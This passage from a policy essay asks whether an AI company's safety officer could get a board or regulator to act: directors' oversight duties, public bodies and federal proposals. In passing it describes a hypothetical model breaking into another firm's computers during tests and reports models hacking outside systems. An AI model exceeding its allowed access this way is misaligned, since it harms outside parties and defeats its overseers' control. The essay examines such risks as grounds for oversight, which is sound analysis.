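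The directors tried to remove the most valuable person in the company and gave the staff almost no evidence for it. Most of the memo's evidence came from one colleague, and Sutskever later testified that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. A board that delays a launch by three weeks because a model broke into another firm's computers is asking much less of its employees, and it has logs to show them. The case therefore doesn't show that no board can discipline a popular chief executive, or that reporting to a board is pointless.

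The crisis was also only partly about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. A law firm that investigated the dismissal concluded in 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. The firm's client was the board that had replaced Toner's, which is a reason for some caution.

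OpenAI's formal structure is still fairly strong. Under the reorganisation of October 2025, the foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But most of the same people, including Altman, sit on both boards, so the foundation is a weak outside check. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, joined only the foundation's board, so he is the natural choice for a safety officer to contact.

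### Directors who know

Directors may also act because consciously ignoring a serious warning would breach Delaware's Caremark duty and expose them to a lawsuit. A dated report from a safety officer takes away the defence that they never heard of the danger.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court treated directors' duty of oversight as part of their duty of loyalty. That makes the duty harder to escape, because a company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

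The main safety case after Blue Bell's concerned Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and had no rule that managers should report safety problems to it. The directors held their first call about the October crash almost four weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the case proceed on the claims that the board had no system for monitoring safety and that the directors had ignored the warning from the first crash.

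Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, one of the largest sums in a case of this kind, but insurers paid it, so the directors lost reputation and time rather than savings. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety and to set up an ombudsperson programme, which lets certain employees raise safety concerns with someone outside their line of management. These changes were not enough to fix the factory. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it.

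Courts also protect directors who respond to a problem, even if they respond badly. In the McDonald's litigation, the court dismissed the claims against the directors, who had taken some steps once they learned of the harassment. A board that receives a safety officer's report could probably satisfy the duty by asking management to look into it. That is still better than what Blue Bell's board did, but the launch might go ahead in the meantime.

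For an AI company, it matters a great deal whether the officer's report describes a business risk or a violation of law. Delaware judges are reluctant to punish directors for taking even foolish business risks, but are much more willing to punish them for ignoring lawbreaking. Directors can treat "this model worries me" as a matter of commercial judgement, but they can't easily do that when the officer reports that the tests broke the safety framework California law requires the company to follow.

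The report should also go to the board as a formal document. Before suing, shareholders can demand to inspect certain company records. Since a 2025 change to Delaware law, these have been mainly minutes and materials that the board received, so shareholders may never find out about a warning given by phone.

SpaceX, a Texas company, has largely removed this threat by requiring shareholders to own at least 3% of its stock before suing on its behalf. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* values that stake at roughly $37 billion. The suit would also have to go to the Texas Business Court, with arbitration as a fallback, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* are certain that somebody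 will challenge the company's restrictions on shareholder disputes in court. Until a challenge succeeds, xAI's directors have much less to fear from an unanswered report than Alphabet's do.

### Who would take the call

Suppose the invented AI company has a safety officer who has the evaluator's logs. The board has asked management to look into them, and the launch is still three weeks away. The officer calls every public body that might help.

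| Public body | What it can do | Technical staff | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Emergency and cybersecurity staff, with little AI expertise | No |
| California Attorney General | Can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Has announced plans to hire an AI expert | SB 53 gives no such power |
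| New York's new office, from 1 January 2027 | Receives reports and oversees large developers | Still being set up, in a department that has long examined banks | The RAISE Act gives no such power |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can fine | Has a unit for AI safety | Yes, on the EU market |
| White House AI task force | Negotiates commitments and deadlines with companies | Not public | By no specific law, though the administration has held models back |
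| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models by agreement with developers | Specialists, who depend on developers for access | No |

The Californian offices would probably take the call but could do little before the launch. Ganz and Koch wrote that the state government has almost no AI expertise. They cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Complete agreement usually means the sample was small or drawn from people who were already worried. Even so, a safety officer who shared their doubts would be less inclined to risk a career by calling. Ganz and Koch expect SB 53 to help because it forces the state to hire people who can assess a report.

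The Attorney General could sue the company for breaking its framework, but three weeks is a very short time for a lawsuit. The office might ask a judge for an emergency order under California's general law against unlawful business practices, though nobody has tried that against an AI model.

Before it was rewritten, New York's RAISE Act would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's new office does have an advantage over California's because it belongs to a department whose examiners are used to asking companies difficult questions.

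The EU AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the office, has been able to require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models on the European market. The office could therefore keep the new model out of Europe, but it probably couldn't stop an American company from testing it in the United States. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, and Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders may use it if nobody at home can understand them. But Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code does not list European regulators among the people to whom an employee can safely report.

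The federal government is the hardest to classify. No American statute requires a licence to release a frontier model. But according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. An officer who reached the right person in Washington might therefore get a faster result than anywhere else. But the criteria aren't public, and the officer couldn't know in advance whether the same facts would lead the government to stop a launch, make a friendly call to the chief executive or do nothing.

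CAISI, the testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, has the people most likely to understand the logs, but it cannot issue orders and needs the company's cooperation to examine the model. The officials who can stop a model mostly work elsewhere.

### A supervisor that can withdraw permission

A British bank's risk officer would have a much easier time getting regulators to act. The regulators approved the officer's appointment, so they already know who the officer is and what the officer is responsible for. They can withdraw that approval, and they can restrict or cancel the bank's permission to do business, usually without waiting for a trial. A chief executive who knows this has a reason to resolve the problem before the officer reports it to the regulators.

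No AI regulator in the table approves a developer's safety officer, and none can take away a developer's general permission to operate, because developers don't need that permission.

But strong powers don't guarantee action. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The bank had also gone about eight months of the previous year without a chief risk officer. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. They acted too slowly even though they had the information, staff and legal power they needed. An AI regulator with the same powers could make the same mistake, particularly with a fast-growing company that politicians admired.

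The premise about regulators is therefore the weakest of the five in late 2026. A board has the power to act on a report, but most of the US officials who would receive one could only read it and perhaps sue later.

### False assurance

If boards might not act and regulators often can't, a safety officer could do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Directors may stop asking about tests because the officer is supposed to be watching them. Legislators may think they have dealt with the problem. Customers see the title and don't ask whether the officer can be dismissed for something they wrote. The banks that had to appoint risk officers after the financial crisis could all show that they had one, but as far as researchers could tell, they became no safer.

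Defenders reply that even a weak role leaves a record of who knew what, and when. Boeing's shareholders built their complaint largely from the board's own documents. Basu noted a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives who expect their reply to a warning to become public may write it more carefully, and some will make a better decision so that they can give a good reply.

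The reply is sound only if the record survives and an outsider can get it. Sutskever, fearing leaks, sent his memo through a service that deletes messages after they are read. Companies can also route sensitive reports through their lawyers and claim they are confidential legal advice. A law that creates a safety officer should require the company to keep the officer's reports and management's answers for some years and show them to the regulator on request, which would cost very little.

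The record also helps investigators and courts only after an accident, which is too late for the people the model harmed. Its effect before an accident depends on how much executives fear those investigators and courts. They may not fear them much at a company where one person controls the votes and shareholders need $37 billion in stock to sue.

A weak safety officer is probably better than none, as long as outsiders can see how weak the officer is. The role gives false assurance when its title implies powers the officer lacks. A company can make this misunderstanding much less likely by publishing who can dismiss the officer and how often the officer met the independent directors alone in the past year, but most developers publish neither.

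### Proposals in Washington

Several proposals for a federal law would give the officer someone better to report to, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

The proposal closest to bank supervision is ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from August 2026. It would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. The government would set minimum standards for the frameworks. A standing team of federal examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's teams for the largest banks, would check whether companies followed them. A whistleblower's report could trigger a special examination.

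Senior officials could also order a company to halt development, internal use or release. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. A break-in that damaged nothing might not meet that test. The invented company's officer would get more help from another of ARI's rules, under which work stops if people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate and doesn't resume until they resolve it. British nuclear regulators use hold points in much the same way. ARI doesn't specify who may raise such a dispute, but the safety officer should be allowed to.

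The proposal is much weaker on the officer's position. It has no rule on who can dismiss the officer, gives the officer no right to meet the directors alone, and places the duty to report on the company rather than the officer. Anthropic's short proposal of 2025 left the same gaps. The examiners partly make up for them, since they can ask to see the officer without waiting to be contacted. But a company could still appoint someone who would never give the examiners useful information.

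OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 relies on CAISI instead. The centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, and an independent firm would audit each large developer every year. Khan (2026) finds in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that, under the plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. Anthropic published a rival plan eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests, as aviation regulators can with aircraft.

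Khan's most serious objection is that OpenAI's plan would replace state laws with a federal law on the same risks before there are agreed methods for measuring loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. CAISI would have to work out those methods afterwards, so if Congress cancelled the state laws first, a safety officer might have no working regulator to report to for some years. ARI would avoid this by letting a federal rule replace a state requirement only where the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well.

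Another idea is to put evaluators inside the companies permanently. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei proposed requiring this by law, along with outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as a commitment to accept embedded evaluators whatever its competitors do, while the company wants the rest of its plan for slowing development to apply to the whole industry. An embedded evaluator would be a great help to a safety officer, because the two could compare notes every week and the officer wouldn't have to decide alone whether something was serious enough for a formal report.

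David Sacks, the presidential adviser, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, according to Axios. The charge has some merit. Khan points out that audits and tests before release make it more expensive for a start-up to reach the frontier, and that a regulator free to revise its own standards will hear most from the companies with the most expertise. ARI's spending threshold would spare most start-ups. But the charge applies more to the details of a plan than to the idea of inspection, because a company that wanted a compliant regulator would be unlikely to start by inviting it to read the company's logs.

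A more practical worry is that companies will capture the evaluators who work inside them. Evaluators who spend years with the same researchers come to like them, and may hope for a much better-paid job at the company. Nuclear regulators rotate their resident inspectors for this reason, but that was not enough at Millstone and Davis-Besse. ARI would rotate examiners and restrict their moves to jobs at the companies they examine. The government may find those rules hard to keep because there are only a few companies to cover and few people qualified to do the work.

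Khan also asks who should employ the assessors. OpenAI would rely on private firms that mostly don't exist yet. Khan suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are roughly five frontier developers. ARI similarly wants the government to do all the examinations at first and keep a share of them permanently. This matters to a safety officer because a government examiner works for the people who could issue the order, whereas a private assessor whom the company has chosen and paid can only pass the warning on.
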